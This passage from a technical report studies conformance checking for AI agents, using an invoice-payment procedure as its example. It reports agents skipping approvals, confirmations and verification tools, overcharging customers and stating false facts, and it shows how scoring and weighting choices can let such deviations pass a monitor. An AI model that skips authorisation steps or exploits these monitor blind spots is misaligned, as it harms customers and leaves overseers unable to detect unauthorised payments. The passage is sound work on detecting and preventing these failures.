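The repair depends on which lists the company accepts. If the company lets the agent pay invoices under $100 without approval and adds R M B P L to the accepted lists, an unapproved payment of $50,000 will also match that list perfectly. Each list therefore needs a condition for when it applies, and the program should compare the run only with the lists that apply. Even then, more lists give a bad run more chances to resemble a good one. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, calls its best-route score "an optimistic measure" because the program chooses the route after seeing the run. The toolkit does at least use the same route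 for every score in a row of results.

Collecting the lists from successful runs can build mistakes into the standard, just as process discovery can. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, merging at least five successful runs of each task into a branching reference. Any successful run could go into a reference, even though *AgentLens* classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs as "lucky passes", with faults such as blind retries or missing verification.

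*Automated Discovery of Business Process Simulation Models from Event Logs* (Camargo, Dumas and González-Rojas, 2019) makes a similar repair without listing every order. It changes the edit distance so that swapping two parallel steps adds nothing to the distance. The program treats two steps as parallel if past records sometimes show the first directly followed by the second and sometimes the reverse. Swapping M and B would then correctly add nothing. But if the agent has ever paid immediately before getting approval, the records contain both A P and P A, and swapping those steps would add nothing either. Camargo and colleagues say the rule isn't fail-proof. For payments, it seems much safer to take the parallel steps from the written procedure.

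### Dilution in long procedures

A skipped step also changes normalised scores less as the procedure gets longer. If a run skips one of n steps and does the rest correctly, D is 1 and the lengths are n and n − 1, so the normalised distance is 1/n. If the skipped step is in the middle, pair F1 is 2(n − 3)/(2n − 3).

| Steps in the procedure | Path correctness with one step missing | Pair F1 with one middle step missing |
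|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A monitor that raises an alarm when path correctness falls below 0.9 would catch the missing approval in the six-step procedure. If the company splits the same work into 20 smaller steps, the monitor would no longer catch the missing approval, although the risk to the money is the same.

For other purposes, normalising is meant to shrink the distance in this way. Fisman and colleagues, who work on checking software, want to measure the average number of edits per step. With their preferred measure, four edits give a distance of 4/7 between two short sequences and 4/100 between two sequences of a hundred letters, and they regard the longer pair as more similar. They also want an error that repeats regularly to count only once, and CORE's normalised distance has this property too.

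Both features cause problems when an agent handles invoices in batches. If one trace covers 50 invoices and the agent skips every approval, path correctness is 0.83, the same as for a trace of one unapproved invoice. If it skips one approval in the batch, the score is 0.997. Giving each invoice its own trace avoids this. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting where violations occur and how often a run contains any violation, since long runs can look safe on average and still include rare, catastrophic failures.

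A score can also be computed without dividing by length. *AgentLTL* uses exp(−d), where d is its weighted edit distance, as a reward for training agents. One missing step gives 0.37 whether the procedure has six steps or a hundred. However, harmless differences add up. Five unnecessary lookups lower the score to 0.007 if nothing removes them first, while an unapproved payment lowers it only to 0.37.

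## Matching a run to a process model and pricing each mismatch

A program can compare a run directly with a Petri net of the invoice procedure and assign different penalties to different mismatches, so a missing approval no longer has to count the same as a missing log entry. The penalties need to be chosen carefully, because a high penalty for a missing approval does nothing about an agent that pays first and gets the approval afterwards.

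### Token replay

An older method, token replay, plays the run through the net one recorded step at a time. When a step needs a token that isn't there, the program creates one, counts it as missing and carries on. When the run ends, it counts the tokens left behind. Rozinat and van der Aalst combine the counts into a fitness score from 0 to 1:

½ × (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining / produced)

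In the pay-first run, P needs a token from A, which has not run yet, so the program adds the missing token. A then produces its token too late for any step to use it. One token is missing and one remains, out of eight consumed and eight produced (including the tokens that mark the start and end of the run), so fitness is 0.875. The run with the harmless swap has no missing or remaining tokens, so its fitness is 1.

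Rozinat and van der Aalst point out that a series of missing steps adds no more to the penalty than a single missing step. An agent that goes straight from R to P, skipping M, B and A, leaves one token missing and two remaining, the same as an agent that skips only A. The agent that skips all three has lower fitness, 0.68 against 0.77, only because its shorter run moves fewer tokens.

### Alignments

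An alignment compares the whole trace with a whole run that the procedure allows. A matched step appears in both. An extra step, called a log move in process mining, appears only in the trace. A missing step, or model move, appears only in the allowed run.

A cost function assigns a penalty to each extra or missing step and zero to each matched step. The simplest one assigns 1 to every mismatch. The program then looks for the alignment with the lowest total, a technique that Rehse and colleagues describe as the current state of the art in conformance checking.

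Bloemen, van Zelst and colleagues describe the search as a shortest-path problem. Each point combines a position in the trace with a position in the procedure. Each matched, extra or missing step links one point to another, and the length of the link is the penalty for that step.

For pay first, the program matches R, M and B for free. The next recorded step is P, but the procedure allows only A. The program can either treat P as an extra step or assume a missing A, at a cost of 1 each way. Both routes reach the end at a total cost of 2:

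| Explanation | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment misplaced | Trace | R | M | B | P | A | – | L |
| | Procedure | R | M | B | – | A | P | L |
| Approval misplaced | Trace | R | M | B | – | P | A | L |
| | Procedure | R | M | B | A | P | – | L |

If the program treats the early payment as an extra step, it counts the payment expected after the approval as missing, because no other payment in the trace matches it. If it instead treats the approval expected before the payment as missing, it counts the late approval as extra.

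The usual search method, A*, repeatedly extends the partial alignment with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete alignment it selects has the lowest possible cost.

Alignment fitness is one minus the ratio of the lowest cost to the worst-case cost. In the worst case nothing matches, so every recorded step is extra and every step of the shortest allowed run is missing. The pay-first run has six recorded steps and the procedure has six, so the worst-case cost is 12 and fitness is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. The no-approval run scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. The harmless swap scores 1 because the net allows its order.

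With unit costs, as with edit distance, a run with no approval still scores better than one that pays first, and a single mismatch still lowers the score less in a long procedure. If an agent skips one step of 60, the cost is 1 out of a possible 59 + 60 = 119, so fitness is 0.99.

### Pricing a missing approval

Suppose the company raises the penalty for a missing approval to 10 and leaves the penalty for every other mismatch at 1. The table gives the total penalty for each run, with fitness in brackets. In the right-hand column, an extra payment also carries a penalty of 10. The bottom row adds a run in which the agent pays twice.

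| Run | Every mismatch costs 1 | Missing approval costs 10 | Missing approval and extra payment cost 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) |
| Pay first | 2 (0.83) | 2 (0.90) | 11 (0.63) |
| No approval | 1 (0.91) | 10 (0.50) | 10 (0.66) |
| No log | 1 (0.91) | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.97) |
| Fast run | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) |
| Paid twice (R M B A P P L) | 1 (0.92) | 1 (0.95) | 10 (0.75) |

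The "no approval" run now has a penalty of 10, as the company intended, but the "pay first" run still has a penalty of 2. Because "pay first" contains an approval, the alignment with the lowest penalty matches that approval and treats the payment as misplaced, so the new penalty doesn't apply. The fitness of "pay first" even rises from 0.83 to 0.90, because the maximum possible penalty has grown. With an alarm threshold of 0.85, the company's attempt to be stricter about approvals would have silenced the alarm for "pay first".

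Also raising the cost of an extra payment to 10 closes this gap, because both explanations of the pay-first run then cost 11. The higher cost catches an agent that pays twice, too, which unit costs treat as no worse than a missing log entry. Fitness is still awkward, because the score for the no-approval run rises from 0.50 to 0.66 although its cost hasn't changed. When mismatches have different costs, a threshold on total cost is easier to reason about than one on fitness.

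Setting the cost of a *missing* payment to 10 would also bring pay first to 11, but it would penalize an agent for stopping, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Even if only the missing approval costs 10, an agent that finds a duplicate invoice after M and ends the run there lacks B, A, P and L, for a total cost of 13, which is more than the cost of paying without approval. The net needs an exit for cancelled invoices before anyone raises these costs.

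Alternatively, the monitor can keep Precedence(A, P) as a mandatory rule outside the score. The rule tests only whether an approval came before the payment, so a missing approval breaks it even if the score favors an explanation with a lower penalty. This seems safer for payments, since whoever sets the penalties would otherwise have to check every combination for a loophole. To catch an agent that pays twice, the company would still need AlternatePrecedence(A, P) or a high penalty for an extra payment.

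### Finding out what happened before pricing it

Analysts usually set the penalty for each mismatch by judgment. Alizadeh, de Leoni and Zannone object in *History-based Construction of Alignments for Conformance Checking* that the account of what happened can then change with the purpose of the analysis. In their example, the record of an Italian traffic fine shows that the police created and sent the fine and that two later steps followed, but it shows no notification.

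If an extra step carries a penalty of 5 and a missing step a penalty of 1, the explanation with the lowest total penalty is a missing notification. An analyst who wants to reduce complaints from citizens might then raise the penalty for a missing notification to 5 and lower the penalty for extra steps to 1. The explanation with the lowest total penalty is now that the two later steps were extra and nothing was missing. The analyst raised the penalty to take missing notifications seriously, but the change removed the one in this record from the diagnosis. Pay first goes wrong for the same reason.

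Alizadeh and colleagues propose two cost functions, one to find the most probable explanation of the trace and another to rate the severity of the deviations in that explanation. They develop only the first and leave judging severity to the analyst.

Unit costs don't determine which alignment should explain pay first, because the two alignments tie at 2. Suppose the severity list assigns 10 to a missing approval and 1 to everything else. The severity is then 2 if the software returns the alignment with the misplaced payment, and 11 if it returns the one with the misplaced approval. An arbitrary choice inside a software library could therefore determine whether the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor could instead score all the lowest-cost alignments and use the highest severity, which takes more computing time but seems right for payments. It could also break the tie with information from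 past runs.

### Prices learned from past runs

To set the penalty for a missing step, Alizadeh and colleagues look at past runs that reached the same point and find the share *p* in which that step came next. One of their formulas sets the penalty at 1 + log(1/*p*), so the penalty is lower when the missing step was more likely. For an extra step, *p* is the share of those runs in which the step never came later.

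In the worked example, 110 past runs had reached the point just after a notification. A payment came next in 100 of them, so assuming an unrecorded payment carries a penalty of 1.04. Another step came next in only 10, so assuming that step went unrecorded carries a penalty of 2.04. The penalty is infinite for a step that never came next.

This resolves the tie in the "pay first" example sensibly. If every past run that reached the end of the bank check went on to payment, treating the early payment as extra carries an infinite penalty. Treating the approval as missing carries a penalty of 1, and treating the late approval as extra adds another 1. The program therefore treats the approval as missing when the agent paid, and the severity list can apply a penalty of 11.

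Alizadeh and colleagues tested their mismatch penalties by altering good runs and checking how often the program recovered the original. They generated 10,000 credit requests, added and removed steps in a fifth of them, and used the rest as history. They repeated the test on 142,408 real traffic fines. The table shows the share of originals recovered.

| Amount of change, relative to the run's length | Credit requests, learned prices | Credit requests, standard prices | Traffic fines, learned prices | Traffic fines, standard prices |
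|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 87% | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 71% | 89% | 87% |
| 40% | 64% | 60% | 76% | 74% |

Learning the mismatch penalties helps a little, but the amount of change matters much more. When a run departs a long way from the procedure, the explanation with the lowest total penalty is often wrong with either set of penalties. The changes were also random, whereas an agent may well skip the particular steps that make it wait.

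Learned prices would be a poor measure of severity. If the manager approved every past invoice, *p* for the approval is 1 and a missing approval gets the lowest possible price. That makes sense for working out what probably happened, since a step that always happens may have gone unrecorded. But a company that used the same prices to decide on alarms would give the lowest priority to the absence of its most reliable safeguards.

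Frequency can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a process with two routes from x to y. One has 50 steps and accounts for 99% of runs, and the other has one step and accounts for 1%. The trace contains only x and y. With a penalty of 1/*p* for each missing step, the rare step adds 100 and the 50 common steps add about 50 together, so the program reports 50 missing steps. With 1 + log(1/*p*), the rare step adds only 3, so the program reports one missing step. An invoice procedure with a short route for urgent payments could have the same problem.

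A legitimate route that has never occurred gets an infinite penalty, so someone has to set the penalties for new exceptions by hand. Alizadeh and colleagues calculate penalties only from past runs that fit the procedure, so that past breaches don't affect them. They acknowledge the objection that this underestimates how often people take the routes where they make the most errors. In *Constructing Probable Explanations of Nonconformity*, they extend the approach to the data recorded with each step, which for invoices might include the amount.

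### Prices based on consequences

A price that measures severity should reflect what the deviation is likely to cost the company. Suppose the average invoice is $5,000, one unapproved payment in fifty turns out to be wrong, and the company recovers half the money. The company then loses an average of $50 per unapproved payment. If a missing log entry takes $5 of a clerk's time, a missing approval should be priced 10 times as high. For a $50,000 invoice, the same assumptions make it 100 times as high, so one price for every missing approval is too crude.

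Other details matter besides the amount. Alizadeh and colleagues mention earlier security work that based the penalty on the activity, the role of the person performing it and the data they accessed. An invoice monitor could likewise assign a high penalty to an approval that the agent gave itself, even though the step matches the procedure.

Some of this work comes from research on "break-the-glass" access, which lets staff bypass access rules in emergencies. *Auditing of User Behavior* (Alizadeh, 2018) explains that most healthcare systems allow this because rigid rules don't suit a hospital, but that staff can misuse it. *Controlling break-the-glass through alignment* (Adriansyah, van Dongen and Zannone, 2013) proposes a framework to limit the misuse by measuring how far the work departs from the specification and revoking the emergency permissions when the deviations become too severe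 to tolerate.

They also extend alignments to recognise swaps and replacements as distinct deviations. This is another remedy for pay first. A monitor could report "payment and approval swapped" and give the swap its own penalty, instead of reporting an extra payment and a missing one as an ordinary alignment does.

The company could use the same idea for urgent payments. It might let the agent pay before approval when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, but withdraw that permission if the agent also skips the bank check. The monitor would have to align an unfinished run to produce a result before the money is sent. *Privacy analysis of user behavior using alignments* (2013) instead detects and quantifies infringements from records, without preventing them.

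### How long the search takes

How hard it is to find an optimal alignment depends on the form of the procedure. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for safe Petri nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and no known algorithm solves either kind in polynomial time. The result holds even for workflow nets that can always finish properly, the usual kind in process mining.

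Process trees are more restricted models that build a procedure from nested blocks, such as steps in sequence, steps in parallel or a choice between steps. Schwanen and van der Aalst show that the problem is still NP-complete for process trees in general, but in earlier work they found a polynomial-time method for trees in which each step appears only once.

The invoice procedure (R, then M and B in parallel, then A, P and L) belongs to this easy class. It would no longer belong if the company required another bank check just before large payments and labeled both checks B. Giving the later check its own label would put the procedure back in the class, provided that the trace shows which check is which.

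For short procedures, the search is fast in practice. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments, where runs had only about seven steps, a credit request took about 0.26 milliseconds on average when changes amounted to 10% of its length, and 3 milliseconds when they amounted to 40%. The increase matters more than the times themselves, because the runs that depart furthest from the procedure take the longest and are the most important to catch. A monitor that has to decide before a payment goes out needs a time limit for the search. It can test the mandatory rules first, since each needs only one pass through the trace.

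### A test on railway-control software

In *Architecting software monitors for control-flow anomaly detection through large language models*, Vitale, Flammini and colleagues (2026) tested alignments on a procedure from ERTMS/ETCS, the European train control standard. At the start of a journey, the system checks the driver's identity, registers the train with a trackside control centre, reports its position and obtains permission to move. The researchers drew the procedure as a diagram that converts to a Petri net, wrote a prototype of the software and built tests covering 50 paths through it.

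They then asked four language models to add logging statements to the prototype, five times each. Coverage, which is one minus the number of mismatches divided by the total length of the alignments, ranged from 46.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the runs were normal, but average fitness was 86.6% even with the best logging. Vitale and colleagues treat such mismatches as noise from missing or duplicated log entries. A zero-tolerance monitor would have raised many false alarms because of the logging.

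They tested detection on simulated runs in which they had removed steps, swapped steps or inserted unknown ones. Each type of fault had 50 runs, with an average of three changes per run. They compared a plain threshold on fitness with a detector trained on the alignment results of normal runs. The F1 scores in the table combine the share of faulty runs flagged with the share of alarms that were correct.

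| Fault | Faulty runs flagged by the fitness threshold | F1, fitness threshold | F1, trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | 32.4% | 41.6% | 91.8% |
| Wrong order | 70.8% | 76.4% | 94.3% |
| Unknown steps | 24.5% | 29.8% | 94.9% |
| All three | 40.9% | 53.8% | 96.0% |

The fitness threshold found wrongly ordered steps much more often than missing ones. This may be because, as in the invoice runs, a misplaced step adds 2 to the mismatch total and a missing step adds only 1 when all mismatches are weighted equally. The trained detector also used the number of mismatches for each step, so its input included which step was missing. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random faulty run as more anomalous than a random normal one, was 93.7%.

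Judging by the published accuracy and recall, those scores come from a test with 150 faulty runs and only 24 normal ones. The trained detector flagged between four and five of the normal runs on average, a false alarm rate of about 18%. At that rate, a company that correctly processes 1,000 invoices would get about 180 false alarms. Three changes per run are also easier to detect than one missing approval.

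The detector depended heavily on how the software recorded its steps. Vitale and colleagues trained it on runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5's logging, then applied it to runs of the same procedure with logging from the other models. AUC fell to 79.2% with Gemini 3.0 Pro's logging, 45.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 35.2% with Gemini 3.0 Flash's, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that changes how its payment tools write their records should therefore retest the monitor on known good and bad runs, even if the agent and the procedure stay the same.

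## Judging skipped steps

An alignment can show that a step is missing, but someone still has to decide how much the omission matters. It helps to ask whether later steps need the missing step's output, whether the step checks or authorises something, whether it leaves a record, and whether it was unnecessary in this run.

### Four questions about a missing step

For the invoice procedure, the answers might be:

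| Missing step | Do later steps need its result? | Does it check or authorise? | Does it leave a record? | When is it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to an order (M) | Yes, the agreed price | Yes, that the company ordered the goods | Yes, the order number | For bills with no order, such as electricity |
| Bank check (B) | No | Yes, that the account belongs to the supplier | Only in the trace | Almost never |
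| Approval (A) | No | Yes, the payment itself | Yes, who approved it | Only under a written exemption |
| Log entry (L) | Not in this run | No | Yes | Never, but a clerk can add it later |

The run that skipped approval should trigger an immediate alarm because no one authorised the payment. The run that skipped logging is less urgent, since a clerk can add the missing record. The clerk should do so soon, because if the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid next week, another run could pay it again.

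A skipped step is often easy to notice when a later step needs its result. The payment tool, for example, won't run without an amount. If the payment goes through anyway, the agent must have found the amount somewhere else or made it up. *trajectory-judge*, which tests monitors on a simulated support desk, includes a rule checker that compares the values in later calls with those in the customer's request and earlier tool results. An invoice monitor could do the same and flag a payment to an account number that appears nowhere earlier in the trace.

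A missing check or authorisation usually causes no such failure. The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* pays out whether or not the agent has checked that the customer is eligible, as a real payment system would. The test includes 50 runs in which the agent skips that check and refunds the full price of the order. The refund was correct in 25 of them, but in the other 25 a restocking fee applied and the customer received too much. A company that looked only at orders that qualified for a full refund could easily conclude that the eligibility check does nothing. The final message to the customer is, by design, the same as in the correct run, so a judge that reads only the message can't tell that the agent skipped the check.

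### Finding out whether a step is redundant

*Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that records of complete runs can't settle whether a company could do without a step. Suppose two companies always carry out a certain check and have identical records of how their runs ended, but the check never changes anything at one company and catches errors at the other that would otherwise have gone through. No analysis of those records can show which company could drop the check.

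Xu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without individual steps. Their workflow had a planner, two workers that each wrote a solution, a verifier and a summarizer. On one set of 100 programming tasks, they dropped the verifier when both workers' code passed the available tests, and the share of tasks solved rose from 69% to 70%. On another 100 tasks, they dropped the verifier without requiring the code to pass, and the share fell from 63% to 61%. In the two tasks lost, both workers had written the same incorrect code, which the verifier had repaired when it was included.

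The bank check could also be mistaken for a redundant step when the account on the invoice matches the one in the supplier's file. If someone updated the file last week because of a forged email, both would show the fraudster's account.

For approvals, a company can learn something without paying any invoices unapproved, because past refusals show what would have gone through. If managers refused 10 of last year's 2,000 invoices, an agent that skipped every approval would have made 10 payments that the managers didn't want. The other 1,990 approvals changed nothing, although nobody could have known in advance which ones those were. (The true value is probably higher, since staff may submit fewer doubtful invoices when they know a manager will read them.)

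An agent shouldn't decide for itself that an approval is redundant. The procedure gives that decision to a manager so that the agent doesn't make it. Any exemption for small invoices should be written into the procedure.

### A confirmation that ten models skipped

A study of payment agents by Huang and colleagues shows how easily a skipped authorisation can go unnoticed when the results are good. The system they tested comes from *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026). A conversational agent receives the customer's request and passes it to a supervisor for cards or payments. The supervisor passes it to a routing agent, which starts the right workflow, and another agent reports the outcome back up the chain.

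The test set has 1,000 requests, with 250 each for registering a card, retrieving a saved card and making a payment, and 250 irrelevant requests that should be rejected, such as asking for a joke. Huang and colleagues ran every request five times on each of 18 models, for 90,000 runs in total. The payments were simulated.

A correct payment involves 11 visits to agents, counting repeats, with 10 transitions between them. Partway through, control returns to the conversational agent so that the customer can confirm the payment. Ten of the 18 models sometimes skipped this step when the request was direct, such as "Process my payment". Skipping it reduces the run to nine visits and eight transitions.

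Huang and colleagues scored runs with pair F1, which compares the pairs of consecutive agents in a run with those in the expected path. The run that skips the confirmation contains eight of the ten expected pairs, so recall is 8/10, or 80%. It contains no other pairs, so precision is 8/8, or 100%. The score is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1), or 88.9%. Skipping the confirmation creates no unexpected pair because the confirmation is a detour that returns to the agent it started from.

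A payment run that skips the customer's confirmation still scores 88.9% on pair F1, which is high for such an omission, and averaging across runs hides it almost completely. GPT-4.1 completed all 1,250 of its payment runs, scored 100% on a check of handoffs that ignores their order, and averaged 99.96% on pair F1. Each run that skips confirmation loses 11.1 points, so an average loss of 0.04 points means that about four or five runs skipped it. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 99.99%, which means about one run did. At GPT-4.1's rate, a company that handles a million payments a month would take between 3,000 and 4,000 of them without confirmation.

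All of these hidden deviations followed the same nine-visit path. Random omissions would have varied. Huang and colleagues attribute the omissions to how the models interpret certain phrasings, so the same customers could meet the problem every time they pay. Because the path is always the same, a single mandatory rule that confirmation comes before payment would flag every case. A monitor should therefore count the runs that lack each step, as well as averaging their scores.

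The request "Process my payment" doesn't show that a customer has seen the final amount or knows which card the system will charge, although one could argue that the confirmation is redundant because the customer presumably wants to pay. Huang and colleagues object mainly that skipping it leaves a gap in the audit trail that payment-card security rules require. Because the payments were simulated, we can't tell from the study how many real customers would have objected. Eight models never skipped the step, so following the procedure was feasible. Enforcing the confirmation in the software, which the researchers leave for future work, would be safer than relying on a monitor to detect that it's missing.

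### Correct answers without the checks

Agents sometimes skip most of a procedure and still get the right answer. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured how often this happened in 15,475 trials with four open-weight models and 13 kinds of business procedure. The tasks come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of procedures for work such as classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and verifying business customers. A language model drafted the procedures, data and simulated tools, and people checked them. Nandi and colleagues then made some procedures more realistic by adding irrelevant detail and unnecessary tools.

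In one version of the experiment, the agent received the whole procedure at the start, written with MUST, SHOULD and MAY. Schabert and Peters found that in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model, the agent answered correctly after calling fewer than half of the tools expected for the task. In the business-verification domain, such trials accounted for 31% to 49% of the correct answers.

The table gives the numbers for that domain, where each model had 90 tasks in each version of the experiment.

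| Model | Correct, whole procedure at the start | Of these, with under half the tools | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, with under half the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

A monitor that judged only by the result would have passed all of these answers, which is dangerous. For example, an agent that assumes every supplier's bank details are genuine will be right nearly every time, because forged details are rare, but it will miss the forgeries that the bank check exists to catch.

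Writing the procedure more precisely can lead an agent to skip more steps. In a preliminary test with DeepSeek V3.2, Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures with binding words, exact tool names and explicit decision thresholds. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of correct answers reached with under half the tools also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They suggest that the clearer text lets the model infer the answer without looking anything up. Clear decision rules are still worth having, but a company that adds them should also check that the agent ran the tools.

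### Releasing one step at a time

In the other version of the experiment, a server held the procedure and released each instruction only after the agent had carried out the previous step and reported a structured result, so the agent couldn't see ahead. Correct answers reached with fewer than half of the expected tools fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% of trials. The agent called at least half of the expected tools in 95–99% of trials, up from 76–95%, although the effect depends on where the cut-off is set.

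This lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.8 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.7 for GLM 5. Ministral 3 8B, the smallest model, gained 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Each trial also cost between 2.1 and 2.9 times as much, because the system resent the growing conversation to the model at every step.

In the business-verification results, DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 73 correct answers to 35, but the number backed by at least half the tools only fell from 37 to 35, so almost all of the lost answers were shortcuts. For Kimi K2.5, the number backed by at least half the tools rose from 37 to 54 even though total correct answers fell. Whether losing shortcut answers matters depends on the task. A bank verifying a business customer needs the evidence as well as the answer, so a correct guess is of little use. A correct guess may be good enough for sorting videos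 into categories.

Procedures with many branches had a different problem. In video classification, accuracy backed by tools fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models. Schabert and Peters attribute the drop to the agent's inability to look ahead. The approach suits the invoice procedure better because its steps hardly branch.

A company that gives an agent the steps of a procedure one at a time still needs a monitor. The server releases the next step once the agent reports a result, so an agent could report a bank check that it never made, and a monitor could detect this only from the tool calls. The experiment's measure would also miss some failures, because it is based only on the names of the tools called. An agent that compares the wrong account numbers, or ignores the answer, gets the same credit as one that does the check properly.

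Sometimes the skipped step is faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure from their main results because its broken barcode tool gave the wrong answer in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek V3.2 had the whole procedure, it read the answer from the task data instead of relying on the tool, and scored 57%. When it received one step at a time, it followed the procedure and scored 45%. The shortcut produced better answers but hid the broken tool. If many runs skip the same step and the results are good, someone should check the step as well as the agent.

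### Consent that doesn't cover the payment

Cao and colleagues found far more breaches behind apparent successes, using a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and online shop. They counted a success only if the agent also followed policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, had done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

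Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. On the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when successes also had to pass the checks, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, but the researchers reviewed all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of the flags.

These percentages cover all kinds of breaches, not just skipped steps. Many of the breaches were false statements, such as telling a customer that an 11 p.m. flight leaves at 5 p.m. Actions that broke policy, a category that includes missing checks, made up between 24% and 35% of the breaches in the airline cases, depending on the model. The percentages also don't measure harm, because a single minor breach disqualifies a run just as a serious one does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting breaches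 by risk.

Some of their cases show a subtler omission. One customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and the agent charged $209. Two other customers asked for a refund as a travel certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, the agent put the refund on a gift card without asking again. All three runs ended in the state the benchmark expected, and a trace that listed only the step names would show consent followed by payment.

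An invoice monitor should therefore tie each approval to the account that the manager saw, as well as to the amount.

### When a missing step is acceptable

Many missing steps are harmless because they didn't apply, such as matching an electricity bill to an order, or approval and payment when an agent stops at a duplicate invoice. Schabert and Peters allow for such early exits by deciding which tools to expect separately for each task. When the correct answer doesn't show which branch the agent should have taken, they expect the tools that most of the correct runs used. This is practical, but if most of those runs skipped a check, the method wouldn't expect that check.

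It is safer to write the exception into the procedure and tie it to a fact in a company system, such as a supplier's listing as an electricity company, than to rely on the agent's explanation alone. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. An agent could similarly repeat a supplier's claim that an urgent invoice needs no approval.

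Medicine offers the strongest case for tolerance, because a good doctor sometimes has to depart from a guideline. In the trauma resuscitations described earlier, experts judged almost half of the deviations acceptable. *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines* (Leonardi, Montani and colleagues, 2026) examines stroke care in an Italian hospital. The researchers used language models to turn 463 discharge letters into traces and to extract 161 rules from the national guideline, 50 of which applied to the data. Overall conformance was above 86%, but low scores on two of the rules meant very different things.

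Under one rule, doctors should treat fever in patients with ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked blood vessel) with medication, preferably paracetamol, and keep the temperature below 37°C. Only 6% of the relevant traces conformed. In 69% of those that didn't, the patient had a bacterial infection and received antibiotics, and in another 6% the patient had Covid-19 and was treated for it. Leonardi and colleagues regard these as correct adaptations because the doctors treated the cause of the fever instead of the symptom. In most of the remaining cases, the fever went away on its own or began just before the patient left the ward.

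Under the other rule, patients with bleeding in the brain should be treated for high blood pressure, and have the effects of any blood-thinning drugs reversed, as soon as they reach the emergency room. Conformance was much higher, at 62%, but most of the departures were real delays. Treatment began only after the patient reached the neurology ward, which suggested poor coordination between the two departments. A reviewer who started with the lowest-scoring rule, the one on fever, would have found mostly sound decisions.

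The scores measure how often the recorded care matched a rule, but not how much harm the departures caused, because the study didn't compare patient outcomes. The researchers could tell the two rules apart only by reading the cases, where they often found a reason for the departure, such as a diagnosed infection. An invoice monitor can look for similar evidence. A missing order match is easier to accept if the trace shows that the agent searched for an order and found that the supplier never uses them.

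Conformance scores can also miss a skipped step altogether. In the stroke study, a rule may return "not conformant" when a procedure happened too late but "not applicable" when the patient never received it, so a late treatment lowers the score but a missing one doesn't. (Not every rule works this way; the published code for surgically removing a clot counts a missing operation as a breach.) An invoice rule that requires approval within a day of the request has the same weakness, because an agent that never requests approval never breaks it. Precedence(A, P) does detect the missing approval, because it applies to every payment.

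## Judging a changed order

An agent can complete every step of a procedure and still violate it by doing two steps in the wrong order. Most changes of order are harmless, so a monitor needs a way to identify the harmful ones.

### When two steps can change places

Two steps may change places if all of these hold:

- Neither step uses the other's result.
- Neither step authorises the other.
- If the run stopped between them, in either order, the company could accept the state it left behind.

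The last condition is there because agents do stop halfway, for instance when a tool times out. For the invoice procedure, the test gives these answers:

| Steps exchanged | Does one use the other's result? | Does one authorise the other? | State if the run stops halfway in the new order | May they swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and B | No | No | One check done, nothing changed | Yes |
| A and P | No | Yes, A authorises P | The money has gone without approval | No |
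| P and L | Yes, L records the payment's reference number | No | The ledger shows a payment that never happened | No |
| B and A | Only if the manager relies on the bank check | No | An approved payment to an unchecked account, not yet sent | It depends |

The harmless swap passes, and paying first fails. Getting the manager's approval before checking the bank details is harder to judge, because it depends on what the manager is approving. If the approval form tells the manager that the bank details are correct, the check has to come first. If the manager approves only the amount, the two steps can happen in either order, as long as both come before the payment.

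The question about authorisation is easy to leave out because the payment tool needs only an account and an amount. *ParaAgent* (2026), which covers agents that make parallel tool calls, uses a language model to sort pairs of tools into four groups: the later tool needs a value that only the earlier one can supply, the later tool needs a state that the earlier one created or changed, the two just usually appear in that order, or they are independent. If the payment tool won't run without an approval on file, the approval counts as a required state. If the tool pays regardless, approval before payment looks like only the usual order.

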